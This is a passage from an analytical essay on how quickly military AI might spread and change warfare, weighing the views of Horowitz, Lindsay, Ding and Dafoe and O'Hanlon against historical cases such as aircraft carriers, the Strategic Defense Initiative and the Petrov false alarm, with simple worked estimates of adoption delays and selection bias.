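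Horowitz also compares AI with electricity, but he is less sure that AI will favour the countries already ahead. He thinks military AI might spread quickly if it stays close to civilian products, which would narrow the gap between strong and weak states. If the most useful applications come from secret military research, or if computing stays very expensive, the leaders would keep a larger advantage. Ding and Dafoe object to the idea that the gap would narrow quickly, because a military that has bought one dynamo still has to put electricity to use throughout its forces.

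Horowitz's own examples support that objection. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but expected its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack by itself. This account is a little too simple, because British carrier aircraft crippled Italian battleships at Taranto in 1940, and the air force had controlled the British navy's planes for most of the interwar period. In the mid-nineteenth century, all of Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its forces quickly.

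In Horowitz's theory, an innovation spreads more slowly if it is expensive, disrupts an organisation's main work, or threatens the status of its leading officers. Project Maven's software for sorting drone video was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no senior officer's career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, never went into production, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. He admits that related arguments about military culture can become circular, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

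Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, asks what an organisation needs for automation to work. He argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement more valuable. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but someone still has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Companies can rely on shared standards, enforceable agreements and records of many similar transactions, but in war similar cases are rare, enemies falsify data, and leaders disagree about their aims.

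Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan from the 1980s for automated missile defence. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Programmers usually correct military software after it fails in the field, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile defence would have to work the first time, against unfamiliar decoys, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

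Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in routine areas such as logistics and personnel. Part of his argument is out of date. He wrote that the AI of 2023 automated only prediction, but three years later AI agents were planning and carrying out long attacks on test networks. However, those tests had the stable rules and clear goal that he says automation needs. The Iran war also fits his view, since software could rank targets but not determine what would make Iran give in.

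### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

AI can do some of the work that delays its own use, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. AI can write the code that connects a new system to an old database and teach people to use that system. Armed forces already have many of the computers and networks they need, while the first users of electricity had to build power stations.

Ding and Dafoe concede in a note that countries may now adopt new technologies faster than they once did. In his ChinaTalk interview, Danzig compares AI to the market economy, which transformed Europe between 1500 and 1700, and thinks AI could bring changes of similar importance in less than a decade. But he also expects uneven progress and says the Pentagon is well aware of AI but has yet to act on it.

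Even a large speed-up would leave some of the delay. Suppose AI would otherwise take 40 years from 2012 to have its full military effect, and half of that time goes into work that AI can do five times as fast. The delay would fall to:

20 + 20/5 = 24 years

That would bring the date forward from 2052 to 2036. The estimate is generous, because AI could do little of this work before the 2020s. Much of the remaining time is spent passing laws, approving budgets and promoting officers, and AI can't remove fighter pilots' resistance to a drone that would replace them.

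### Faults in reasoning from cases

People who learn about technological surprise from famous examples will overestimate how often it decides wars. In the late nineteenth century, journalists and inventors predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. In the 1930s, rumours of a German "death ray" still worried Britain's Air Ministry enough that it consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a ray unlikely and proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead, which led to radar. In 1944 and 1945, Japan released about 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons towards North America. The balloons were a new weapon and came as a surprise, but they killed only six people.

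An example with invented numbers shows how much such failures could matter. A historian lists ten famous technological surprises and judges six of them decisive, a rate of 60%. A search of the archives then turns up 40 forgotten surprises, of which only two were decisive. The rate falls to:

(6 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 16%

Secrecy can also hide successes, as it hid the reading of Enigma until the 1970s. If the archives contained five unknown decisive surprises, the rate would rise to 13 out of 55, or about 24%.

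Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, studied war since 1914 and concluded that new technology usually disrupted armed forces for a time but rarely transformed war. They treat nuclear weapons and the combined inventions of the First World War as exceptions. Their conclusion is plausible, but they do not count cases and discuss mostly well-known weapons, so forgotten failures are largely missing from their account.

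Even a complete list of comparable surprises might be too short to show much about how often they are decisive. If one of four was decisive, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from less than 1% to about 81%.

Hindsight distorts the cases people remember. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and told some of them how it had ended. They rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore it. Russian officers in 2023 had to weigh the destruction of a bomber at Soltsy among many other Ukrainian attacks. Knowing that Spider's Web followed two years later makes that loss look like an obvious warning.

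The choice of comparison can also determine what officials conclude. If one state has a six-month lead in AI, an official who thinks of the atomic bomb may see a brief chance to dominate, while one who thinks of roadside bombs may see a single round in a long contest. An official who thinks of electricity may hardly care about the lead. It is safer to compare one feature at a time, for instance by using the Soviet bomb to study the effects of theft and military radio to study delays in adoption.

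### Overconfidence as a cause of war

Leaders can also misuse a comparison by expecting AI to win a war quickly. Michael O'Hanlon warns in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that attackers often start wars because they think they have found an easy way to win, often through new technology. In 1914, Germany trusted its railways and arms industry to help it defeat France before turning on Russia. In 2003, American officials hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq an easy war. O'Hanlon thinks AI could be especially tempting because it might seem to let an attacker eliminate the enemy's leaders at the start. The Iranian government's survival after Khamenei's death suggests that such a plan could fall badly short.

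O'Hanlon's list also has a selection problem, because he does not count leaders who trusted a new weapon and stayed at peace. Some of his examples have little to do with technology. For example, he suggests that Vladimir Putin expected an easy war in Ukraine in 2022 because he had seized Crimea so easily in 2014.

The danger he describes is still real, because leaders act on how likely victory seems beforehand. Suppose a leader will attack only if quick victory seems at least 60% likely. If AI raises the true chance from 40% to 45% but enthusiastic advisers put it at 70%, the leader will attack and probably fail.

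Horowitz expects this kind of error early in a technology's life, during "hype periods" when people think it works better than it does. Users then become less likely to look for its mistakes. Later, people may instead distrust a system that has become reliable. He worries particularly about AI that warns of nuclear attack, because developers would have to train it on simulations. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. An officer who trusted AI too much might believe such a false alarm. Horowitz thinks states are less likely to take such risks if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.
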